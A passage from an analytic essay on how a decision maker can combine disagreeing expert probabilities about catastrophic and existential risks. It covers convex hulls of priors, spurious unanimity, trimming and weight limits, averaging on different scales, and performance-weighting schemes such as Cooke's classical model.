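Together these are equivalent to society's utility being a weighted sum of individual utilities and its set C satisfying C ⊆ conv{p₁, …, pₙ}, the convex hull of p₁, …, pₙ. To replace ⊆ with =, Alon and Gayer add Social Ambiguity Avoidance, which requires society to prefer betting on E to betting on F if everyone agrees on the probability of E and at least one person thinks E more likely than F.

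The axiom gives every individual a veto. Suppose nine experts think a vaccine programme has a 90% chance of working and a tenth thinks 40%. All ten agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under the axiom, society must prefer winning a prize if the coin lands heads to winning the same prize if the vaccine programme works. Anyone who doubts that a lone dissenter should have so much power will also doubt the axiom, so it gives them little reason to accept the hull.

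Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, needs only one axiom. Society must prefer f to g if f, under every reasonable probability, is better for everyone than g is under at least one reasonable probability. For a maxmin society, this implies that its set of priors equals the set of reasonable probabilities. But Li takes the reasonable probabilities as given, so the theorem yields the hull only if we already count every weighted average of the experts' probabilities as reasonable.

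Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, allow individuals to hold sets of probabilities Pᵢ, and to prefer one policy to another only if it does better under every probability in their set. In their example, France thinks a climate policy leaves a 10% to 50% chance of 4°C of warming, while Britain thinks 40% to 60%. If the European Commission must follow every unanimous preference, even between governments with different interests, its set has to lie in the overlap of theirs, from 40% to 50%. If it must follow them only where their tastes agree, its set P₀ has to satisfy

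P₀ ⊆ conv(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ),

which here means staying between 10% and 60%. Experts who each give one number rarely have any overlap, so for most surveys only the second condition is of use. It too is just an outer limit, and the Commission could satisfy it with a single probability.

### Nine experts against one

Crès and colleagues themselves consider the full hull "a little extreme". The hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts put an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, or nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4.

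The hull does not depend on how many experts gave each probability. This has some merit when nine experts have all relied on the same model, because they provide little more evidence than one, and counting them separately would give that model too much weight. But if the nine worked independently and reached the same answer by different methods, their agreement ought to count for something, and the hull does not reflect it.

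Admitting every expert's probability also lets one extreme answer set the bound. In the 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders, for example, the median answer was 25% and the highest was 95%. Someone who uses the median would pay up to 25 for a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000. A maxmin chooser who uses the hull would pay up to 95, nearly four times as much, because of one respondent's answer.

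Large surveys make this worse, because adding an expert can widen the hull but never narrow it. If each respondent has a 2% chance of giving a wildly high answer, perhaps by misreading the question, the chance of at least one such answer is 18% in a panel of 10, 83% in a panel of 88 and over 99% in a panel of 272. In a survey of thousands, the hull is likely to stretch from almost 0 to almost 1, and a maxmin chooser would then buy nearly any safeguard that would be worth its price if the catastrophe were certain. It is strange for a method of representing evidence to make people act as if they knew less when they consult more experts. A smaller weight set can limit this effect, but someone has to choose the set.

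### When all the experts are wrong

The hull can also be too narrow. If ten experts all say 1%, it contains only 1%, and the decision maker faces no ambiguity even if the evidence is thin. Alon and Gayer present this as an advantage, since society "does not add ambiguity beyond disagreement on beliefs". That seems right if the experts reached their estimates independently and from good data. But people who study existential risk read the same papers and can make the same mistakes. Most respondents in the biosecurity study did so when they predicted AI's progress in virology.

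Crès and colleagues offer an interpretation that makes sense of the hull. The decision maker can imagine that exactly one expert has the true probabilities, and treat each weight λᵢ as the chance that it is expert i. They stress that this is only a metaphor and that their model has no notion of truth. The weights lose this meaning if nobody on the panel is right.

Economists have also proposed using the hull when beliefs are known to be biased. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a criterion that Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014 for a planner who worries that biases have distorted people's beliefs in different ways. The planner takes the hull of everyone's beliefs as the plausible set and prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every belief in that set, which leaves many policies unranked. The criterion also works only if the biases point in different directions,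 so that the truth lies in between. If everyone underestimates events that have never happened, the true probability of an engineered pandemic may be above the highest estimate.

A decision maker who suspects such a shared bias has a reason to include probabilities outside the hull, like the minister who added 8%. But she then has to explain why she knows better than all her experts, and she can't use the hull to decide how far outside it to go.

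### Two independent risks

The hull also contains the averages that, as noted earlier, deny an independence all the experts believe in. Suppose one expert gives an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war a 10% chance each, another gives each 50%, and both consider the two risks independent. The first puts the chance of both at 1% and the second at 25%. Their equal mixture gives each risk 30% but gives both together 13%, while independence would require 9%. In general, if the experts give each risk a and b, and the first has weight λ, the joint probability is too high by

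λ(1 − λ)(a − b)².

This is zero only if the experts agree or one has all the weight. Under the equal mixture, news of a pandemic would raise the probability of nuclear war from 30% to 43%, although both experts consider the two events independent.

Levi defends the mixtures as potential compromises. He argues that people who disagree and want to investigate further should start from a position that doesn't prejudge the result, and that ruling out every compromise between them would prejudge it. A critic can reply that a distribution is a poor compromise if it denies the one thing both experts agree on. The critic may prefer to keep only the two original distributions, or to look for compromises that preserve independence.

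Levi's side can answer that, in the mixture, the pandemic is evidence that the pessimistic expert was right, so anyone unsure which expert to trust should then consider war more likely too. The pandemic doesn't cause the war or make it physically more likely. On this view, the 13% correctly describes the decision maker's uncertainty, even though each expert is right to treat the events as independent. I find this convincing for a person's degrees of belief, but it doesn't make the 13% a possible physical chance.

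Insisting on independence can also lead someone to reject a bet that both experts would take. Consider a bet that pays 6 for certain, loses 60 if there is a pandemic, and pays another 100 if there is both a pandemic and a war. The first expert, who gives each risk 10%, values it at 6 − 6 + 1 = 1. The second, who gives each risk 50%, values it at 6 − 30 + 25 = 1. The equal mixture of their distributions also gives 1. But someone who gives each risk 30% and treats them as independent values the bet at 6 − 18 + 9 = −3 and would turn it down. The problem is worse if we admit every independent distribution that gives each risk between 10% and 50%. That set includes a 50% chance of a pandemic with a 10% chance of war, a combination neither expert believes, which makes the bet worth −19.

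The problem has no practical effect for a maxmin chooser who uses the hull. The lower and upper probabilities of both disasters happening are still 1% and 25%, the experts' own figures.

### Agreement for different reasons

The two experts value that bet equally, but for different reasons. The first expects to collect 6 and see no disaster, while the second thinks a pandemic has an even chance of happening and counts on the payment for a double disaster to make up for it. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and it weakens the argument that a decision maker should always follow her experts when they agree.

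The best-known example is a duel described by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) retell in *Disagreement Aversion*. Two gentlemen agree to fight because each wants to win and believes he will. They have opposite aims and contradictory beliefs, so their agreement is no reason for society to let them fight. According to Bommier and colleagues, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin goes further, arguing that society needn't adopt a unanimous opinion if people disagree about the considerations that led them to it.

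Bommier and colleagues apply this to experts who all share the decision maker's goals. An executive is considering a project that could return −10, 0 or +10. One expert is certain that it will return 0, and the other thinks −10 and +10 are equally likely. Both calculate an expected return of 0, so under the unanimity principle the project is as good as doing nothing. But a cautious executive might worry that the first expert is right that the project can't make money and that the second is right that it could lose some.

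A decision rule is disagreement-averse if the decision maker strictly prefers a sure outcome to an option whenever every expert thinks the sure outcome is at least as good and the experts disagree about how likely the option's various results are. No such rule can always respect unanimity, because the executive would have to be indifferent to the project and also reject it.

Their own rule combines the experts' probabilities separately for each option. For every level of return, the executive averages the experts' probabilities of getting at least that much, leaning towards the lower figure. The experts put the chance of at least 0 at 1 and 0.5, and the chance of +10 at 0 and 0.5. If the lower figure always gets three quarters of the weight, the averages are 0.625 and 0.125, and the project is worth −10 + 6.25 + 1.25 = −2.5. These averages imply a 37.5% chance of losing 10 and a 12.5% chance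 of gaining 10. Both experts think the gain and the loss equally likely, so no weighted average of their opinions gives these chances, which therefore lie outside the hull.

In the examples Bommier and colleagues give, this can be an advantage. Under rules that respect unanimity, becoming more averse to ambiguity can lead to less climate mitigation or lower precautionary savings if no expert is clearly more pessimistic than the others. Under their approach, more disagreement aversion always leads to more cautious choices. The drawback is that the executive would still reject the project if every possible return rose by 1, even though both experts would then expect a profit. Bommier and colleagues accept that following unanimous experts seems natural if one of them is sure to be right. They think disagreement aversion suits cases where probably none of them is right, which may well include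 existential risk.

This objection applies less to the minister's choice about a single catastrophe. All her experts decline the safeguard that costs 6 because they think the catastrophe is too unlikely. Their agreement is genuine and, unless she suspects a shared bias, gives her good reason to keep her upper probability no higher than theirs. Spurious agreement becomes a problem when a decision involves several risks or different degrees of harm, because the experts can then reach the same total in different ways.

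### Experts who reserve judgment

An expert who holds a range of probabilities may be unable to say which of two policies is better. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that society shouldn't ignore such indecision. Under the Pareto* principle they propose, society shouldn't judge policy f to be at least as good as policy g if no individual does.

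The principle is vulnerable to spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same set of priors. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the probability of state A between 0.2 and 0.8, and state B occurs otherwise. A reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Ann can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to her if the probability of A is 0.8. Neither can Bob, because it is worth 10 to him if the probability is 0.2. Under Pareto*, society can't rank the status quo at least as high either, even though the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's tastes differ enough, society can satisfy Pareto* only by ignoring some people's tastes, unless everyone has the same single probability.

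They therefore restrict the principle to choices on which tastes agree. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that it is worthwhile only if the probability of A is at least 0.7. Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. A society that adopted 0.8 as its only probability would stay inside the hull and still approve the reform. The restricted principle rules this out. It holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its set P₀ meets this condition:

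for every choice of p₁ from P₁, …, pₙ from Pₙ, P₀ contains some weighted average of p₁, …, pₙ.

This gives a lower limit on the set, complementing the upper limit from Danan and colleagues. The set must include any probability that all the experts consider plausible. If the experts all hold the same range, a society that respects both limits must adopt exactly that range. For example, if every expert says 0.1% to 5%, a government can't plan using only the 0.1% figure.

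The lower limit is often easy to meet, however. For Ann and Bob, any single probability between 0.3 and 0.6 is enough. If each expert gives only one number, as in most of the surveys of existential risk, there is only one combination to consider, and a set meets the condition if it contains at least one weighted average of the experts' numbers.

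## How can outlying opinions be limited?

The plain average of the experts' probabilities is a single number, while the convex hull is a set bounded by the lowest and highest answers. A decision maker can choose a set between these two without judging which experts are more accurate. She can limit how far the experts' weights can differ from equal, or discard a fixed share of the answers at each end.

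Equal weights are a reasonable starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Weights that stay close to equal

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, give each of N experts a weight of 1/N and then allow every weighting within a distance b of that starting point. In the notation used earlier, the weight set is

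Λ(b) = {λ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σλᵢ = 1, √Σ(λᵢ − 1/N)² ≤ b}.

The square root is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of weights. When b = 0, the set contains only the plain average, and when b = √((N − 1)/N), it is the full hull.

For a single event, the set reduces to a simple interval. Let xᵢ be expert i's probability, x̄ the average and s the standard deviation of the answers (dividing by N). The departures from equal weight add up to zero, so

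Σλᵢxᵢ = x̄ + Σ(λᵢ − 1/N)(xᵢ − x̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum can be no larger than b times √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which equals b√N·s. The lower and upper probabilities are therefore

x̄ − b√N·s and x̄ + b√N·s.

The upper end of the interval is reached when each expert's extra weight is proportional to how far their answer lies above the average: λᵢ = 1/N + b(xᵢ − x̄)/(√N·s). The lower end reverses the sign of the second term. The formula is exact as long as none of these weights is negative. When b is large enough to make one negative, the true interval is narrower than the formula gives, and finding it requires a computer.

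With b = 0.1 and the panel of ten from the previous section, the interval runs from about 0.342 to 0.398 if nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1. If nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4, it runs from about 0.102 to 0.158. Unlike the hull, the interval depends on how many experts give each estimate.

It's hard to have an intuition about a distance between lists of weights, but b also has a more practical meaning. Athanassoglou and Bosetti show that it caps the total weight of any group of n experts at

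n/N + b√(n(N − n)/N),

or at 1 if that is smaller. With ten experts and b = 0.1, no individual can get more than 19.5% of the weight, and no group of five more than about 66%.

However, the same b is more permissive in a larger panel. Suppose each of the ten experts brings nine colleagues who share their view, so that ninety people say 0.4 and ten say 0.1. With b still at 0.1, the interval widens from 0.342–0.398 to 0.28–0.40, although the balance of opinion is the same. Setting b = c/√N for some fixed c solves this, because the interval becomes x̄ ± c·s and the cap on a group depends only on its share of the panel.

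The choice of b can determine a decision. In the earlier panel, where nine experts say 0.1% and one says 5%, the average is below the safeguard's 1% threshold and the hull's upper bound is above it. With b = 0.1, the upper probability is 1.05%, just above the threshold, so a maxmin chooser buys the safeguard. She would refuse if b were below 0.088, which means giving the lone expert at most 18% of the weight. She can at least think about whether to allow that expert more than 18%, whereas few people have a view on whether b should be 0.08 or 0.1.

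### Solar research and tepid water

Athanassoglou and Bosetti tried their model on the European Union's research spending on solar power. In a survey in 2010 and 2011, 16 experts had estimated the probabilities of various costs of solar electricity in 2030 if the EU kept its spending constant, raised it by half, or doubled it. The answers of two experts broke the laws of probability, which left 14 experts. An economic model then converted each possible cost into a benefit for Europe.

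With equal weights, the expected net benefit was about $1.4 billion for constant spending, $7.8 billion for the 50% increase and $20 billion for doubling. As b grew, the worst cases fell to losses of about $3.7 billion, $5.5 billion and $7.4 billion. These losses equal the costs of the three programmes, because at the largest b all the weight can go to an expert who expects no benefit. A maxmin chooser who uses the full hull would therefore keep spending constant. But doubling was best for almost every combination of b and α (the weight on the worst case). Constant spending was best only when both were very high, and the 50% increase was never best.

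This result supports doubling the budget for decision makers with very different attitudes to ambiguity, but it depends on who is in the panel. When Athanassoglou and Bosetti used only three of the experts, whose views differed sharply from the rest, the 50% increase was best for most combinations and doubling was never best.

They also warn that a small b can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks the water in a container is freezing and another thinks it is boiling, and we know one of them is right. A small b then admits only distributions that, as they put it, imply tepid water. They recommend raising b to about √½, which admits each expert's view unmixed, or using a different method.

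An equal mixture gives the water a 50% chance of being freezing and a 50% chance of being boiling. This doesn't imply that the water is tepid, and a bather who believed the mixture would stay out. A small b leaves out the possibility that one of the experts is right. For example, the two sides in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. If we treat each side as one expert and set b = 0.1, the interval is 8.7% to 11.5%, which contains neither estimate. A government could reasonably act on a figure of about 10% if it has no idea whom to believe, but it shouldn't describe that interval as the range of expert opinion.

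### Cutting off the ends

Trimming is easier to explain. The decision maker discards, say, the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the answers and takes the hull of the rest, so her bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the panel's answers.

The evidence for trimming comes mainly from research on averages. Yaniv (1997), in *Weighting and Trimming*, studied trimming as a rule of thumb for combining conflicting estimates and used a computer simulation to test its effect on accuracy. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, compared the plain mean with a trimmed mean and a Winsorized mean, which pulls extreme forecasts in to the nearest remaining value instead of dropping them. The trimmed and Winsorized means were slightly more accurate than the plain mean on their data and made large errors less likely. Their results favour trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or Winsorizing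 15–45%, with higher percentages when the forecasts vary more.

Trimming can also improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, the plain average of people's distributions tends to be underconfident when they disagree, and removing the outer forecasts reduces the problem. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* recommends a trimmed average when individual forecasters are overconfident, because prediction intervals from the mean then contain the true value too often and those from the median too rarely.

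I'd be careful about applying these findings to existential risk. Researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with known answers, and nobody can check which forecasts of extinction were errors. The studies also test a single combined forecast. A trimmed average may well be more accurate than a plain one, but that doesn't mean the 95th percentile is the right upper probability for a cautious government.

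When answers span many orders of magnitude, trimming has very different effects at the two ends. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks. If we convert his AI figures back to risks over the whole period to 2100 and leave out the zeros, cutting 5% from each end raises the lower bound almost 100,000-fold, to the one in a million given earlier, and lowers the upper bound from 92% to 37%. The most a maxmin chooser would pay for the safeguard then falls from 92 to 37.

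In a small panel, trimming can make the bounds jump. The table shows the trimmed bounds for a panel of ten as more experts say 5% and fewer say 0.1%.

| Experts who say 5% | Equal-weight average | Weights within b = 0.1 | One answer trimmed at each end | Full hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% | 0.13% to 1.05% | 0.1% only | 0.1% to 5% |
| 2 | 1.08% | 0.46% to 1.70% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 5% |
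| 5 | 2.55% | 1.78% to 3.32% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 5% |
| 9 | 4.51% | 4.05% to 4.97% | 5% only | 0.1% to 5% |

A lone pessimist has no effect on the trimmed set, but a second one moves the upper probability from 0.1% to 5%. The set is then the same for any number of pessimists from two to eight. With the distance limit, the set changes gradually, which seems more reasonable because one more pessimist is only a little more evidence.

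Answers of exactly zero cause a smaller difficulty. Seven of the 163 tournament answers on extinction from AI were zero. Grilo excludes them, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, and supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If we include them, the 5% cut removes the seven zeros and only about one positive answer, so the lower bound drops to near the smallest positive answers. For nuclear war, 10 of 161 answers were zero, which is more than 5%, so the 5th percentile is also zero.

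This choice makes almost no difference to a maxmin chooser, because the upper percentile hardly moves. It matters more to someone who plans to update her set, because updating can't raise a prior of zero. She can avoid this problem by treating a zero as "below the smallest positive answer", counting it when she ranks the answers but leaving it out of her set of priors.

### Averaging probabilities or orders of magnitude

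Percentiles have an advantage that is easy to miss. They stay the same whether we write the answers as percentages, odds or logarithms, because only the order matters. An average does depend on the scale. Three experts who give a catastrophe 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of about 3.4%. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.1%. (Forecasters more often take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For small probabilities the result is nearly identical.)

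The distance-limited set has the same problem. With b = 0.1, the three answers give an interval of 2.6% to 4.2% if we weight the probabilities, and 0.05% to 0.19% if we weight their logarithms and convert back. Every probability in the first interval is high enough to justify the safeguard and none in the second is, so the decision depends on the choice of scale, whatever the value of α.

Real surveys show the same split. Grilo reports that the tournament's answers on extinction from AI, again without the zeros, have an arithmetic mean of 0.12% a year and a geometric mean of 0.0055% a year. He considers the method of averaging less important than how optimistic or pessimistic a forecaster is, and the two means do differ by only a factor of 22, while the 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 489,000. But over the 78 years to 2100, constant annual rates of 0.12% and 0.0055% give total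 risks of about 8.9% and 0.4%, which fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold.

One argument for the geometric mean is that the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion, even though one in a trillion is a far stronger claim. With the geometric mean of odds, it also doesn't matter whether we combine the experts' estimates before or after they update on shared evidence. If all the experts agree that a discovery multiplies the odds of disaster by four, the geometric mean of their odds rises fourfold too. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that argues for the arithmetic mean, one reader says that averaging log odds has far outperformed averaging probabilities on the questions he cares about, and another cites supporting data from the forecasting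 platform Metaculus.

The essay's own arguments are mostly about coherence. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%. We could rescale each probability to one third, as a commenter suggests, but then the probability of A would depend on whether we also asked about B and C.

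The distortion can be much larger for catastrophes. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes the next global catastrophe and a 0.1% chance that a pandemic does, and another expert gives the reverse. Both think the total risk is 10.1%. If we take geometric means over the three possibilities (AI, pandemic, neither) and rescale them to add up to one, the total risk is only 2.2%, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 10.1%. A decision maker who wants to follow her experts when they are unanimous therefore has a strong reason to use the arithmetic mean.

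An extreme number doesn't always reflect more knowledge. In the essay's example, two people predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second person claims to know something unusual, even though the first person's number is more extreme.

The geometric mean is also easy to manipulate with a very low estimate. Suppose nine experts say 5% and a tenth, who wants to block the safeguard, says one in a quadrillion. The geometric mean falls to 0.21%, which is low enough to block it, whereas the arithmetic mean is still 4.5%. If the tenth expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others say. Leaving him out gives 5%, and replacing his zero with one in a million gives 1.7%, so the result depends on the convention for handling zeros.

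I think the arithmetic mean is the better default for choosing between policies. The benefit of a safeguard is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe, so if one of the experts is right and we don't know which, the expected benefit is the arithmetic mean of their predicted benefits. The record on Metaculus is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean for forecasting ordinary events, but an error in a small probability has different consequences for a forecaster scored on accuracy than for a government facing a loss of 1,000.

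### A warning or an exaggeration?

Limiting outliers is risky because the outlier may be the only person who has seen the threat. Two examples from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show the difficulty. In the first, which a commenter raises against the arithmetic mean, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. We should ignore the tenth. In the second, from a reply to that comment, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and guess one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus.

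Both cases have the same numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right for both. Trimming gives the right answer for the lottery but not for the virus. The arithmetic mean, at about one in 100, is much too high for the lottery and about a tenth of the informed estimate for the virus.

New dangers may well resemble the virus case, because a few specialists are likely to notice them first. Some of those specialists may be unable to publish their reasons, for example because doing so would reveal a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Trimming the highest estimates also removes the ones that would have led a maxmin chooser to act.

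However, if outliers aren't limited, anyone willing to exaggerate can control the bound. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth, who wants more spending, changes his answer from 5% to 99%. The hull's upper probability also rises from 5% to 99%. With b = 0.1 it rises from 1.05% to 19.4%, because the method limits the weight on his answer but not the answer itself. Trimming one answer at each end keeps the upper probability at 0.1%, but this protects the bound only while exaggerators are rare. A group slightly larger than the trimmed share can set the bound wherever it likes. If we cut 5% from each end of a panel of 100, six people are enough.

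*Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) models the problem with some experts who report truthfully and others who try to mislead. A truncated mean is the best rule when the penalty for a mistake is proportional to its size. In more general settings, however, even the best rule remains vulnerable to the misleading experts. The paper leaves to future work the question of how to combine probability forecasts, which give those experts more ways to mislead.

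Exaggeration seems to me a decisive reason not to use the full hull of a large open survey, but not a reason to discard a dissenter unheard. Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest examining the decision over a range of b, and choosing the weights more carefully if small changes alter the answer. If the safeguard is worth buying at every plausible b, nobody needs to decide whether the outlier is right. Otherwise, the decision maker can ask the outlier for his reasons. The person who looked up the genetic sequence can point to the database, while someone who picked 99% to influence a budget will find it harder to produce comparable evidence. With nine experts at 0.1% and one at 5%, the decision maker should buy the safeguard if she thinks the lone expert has more than an 18% chance of being right. His reasons are much better evidence of whether he is right than his distance from the average.

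## Can track records decide who counts?

A decision maker assessing whether a dissenter is right can look at his past judgments as well as his reasons. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, but many experts have answered other questions that have since resolved. She could use how accurate those answers were to give some experts more weight, or to drop some experts' priors from her set.

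### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. For example, an expert on vaccination might estimate the share of unvaccinated children in Europe just before the World Health Organization publishes the figure. For each quantity, she gives a low value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

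These three values divide the scale into four ranges. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write pₗ for these shares and sₗ for the shares in which the true answers to her M questions actually fell. The mismatch is

D = 2M Σ sₗ ln(sₗ/pₗ),

which is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

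With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true answer falls in each outer range and four fall in each inner range. An overconfident expert, with three true answers in each outer range and two in each inner range, scores about 0.002. Of the 322 experts who took part in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. The score is also crude. In one example, two experts give the same ranges, but one scores 0.83 and the other scores 0.39 because four of that expert's medians are exactly right. Hanea and Nane, who give this example, advise against reading much into a gap of that size.

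A second score, for information, rewards precision. For each question it is

Σ fₖ ln(fₖ/rₖ),

where the fₖ are again 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and rₖ is the share of the whole scale that range k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Analysts average this over the questions and multiply it by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight.

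Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.002, and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.6, 0.15 and 0.006, which correspond to weights of about 79%, 20% and 1%. The third expert is the most precise but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude and information scores don't. If the cutoff for calibration scores is 0.05, she gets none. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that makes the weighted average of the experts' forecasts score best on the calibration questions.

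This often leaves very few experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 12 of them, the optimised average had exactly the same scores as the single best expert. A decision maker who adopts such weights is left with one distribution, which doesn't show the panel's disagreement. Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because the experts with positive weight have usually contributed the same knowledge already. That is a good answer if the aim is a single forecast, but it is less reassuring for someone building a set, who needs to know whether the discarded experts held views that nobody else did.

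### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke tested both on the calibration questions. This was an easy test, since the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions. A fair test would use the questions the study was about, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set some calibration questions aside, compute the weights from the rest, and see how well the weighted average predicts the answers to the ones they set aside.

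The early results were mixed. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads five times in ten. If we weight the experts by the probability each gave these results, they get equal weight, and their average is 50%. If we leave out one of the tails and try to predict it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average gives tails only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise gives heads only 32%. Over all ten tosses, the probability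 given to the results falls to about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

Colson and Cooke instead computed the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. (They got that many by dividing up 62 studies in every possible way, so the predictions are far from independent.)

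In Colson and Cooke's test, the performance-weighted average beat the plain average because it was more precise. On held-out questions, it had about twice the plain average's information score but only about three quarters of its calibration score, and the test multiplied the two. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, given how widely calibration scores vary within a panel. That seems fair for an engineer who needs a precise estimate. But ranges that are too narrow are a bigger problem for a government that uses maxmin, because they may leave out the probabilities that would have made it act.

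Suitable calibration questions for existential risk would also be hard to find. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, ideally from the same field as the questions of interest and in the same format, because experts who do well at one kind of task may not do well at another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The model is built for continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more questions. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.4% would have to forecast hundreds of comparable events before we could tell whether 4% would have been better.

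### Dropping experts whom events surprised

Cooke's weights produce a single average, but a track record can also shape a set. Let Lᵢ be the probability that expert i gave in advance to everything that then happened. The decision maker keeps expert i if

Lᵢ ≥ τ × max Lⱼ,

where max Lⱼ is the highest such probability on the panel and τ is a fraction that she chooses. She then updates the remaining distributions by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, designed this likelihood-ratio rule for someone comparing theories about how her data arise, but we can treat each expert's distribution as a theory. (They write α for τ, which would be confusing here because of the alpha-maxmin rule.) With τ = 1 only the best performer stays, and with τ close to 0 everyone does. In simple cases, a standard significance test at the 5% level corresponds to a τ of about 0.15.

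The rule lets a decision maker learn from evidence even if she starts by admitting every probability from 0 to 1. If she admits every possible bias of a coin and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, a τ of 0.15 leaves her with biases between about 40% and 60%. She retests every theory on the whole record whenever new evidence arrives, so a theory she discarded can return.

She learns much less from catastrophes that haven't happened. No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If the annual risk is constant, a τ of 0.15 excludes only values above about 2.3% a year, which still allows an 83% chance of such a war by 2100. This τ excludes no low estimates, because a record with no such war always fits the lowest estimate best.

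### Four surprises in AI

The 2022 tournament offers a better test, since some of its questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* describes four AI outcomes that surprised both groups. Language models scored far higher than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome.

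| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |
| All four, if gold guarantees the rest | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If we treat the four outcomes as independent and multiply their probabilities, the experts gave the results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. With τ = 0.15, we would have to exclude the superforecasters.

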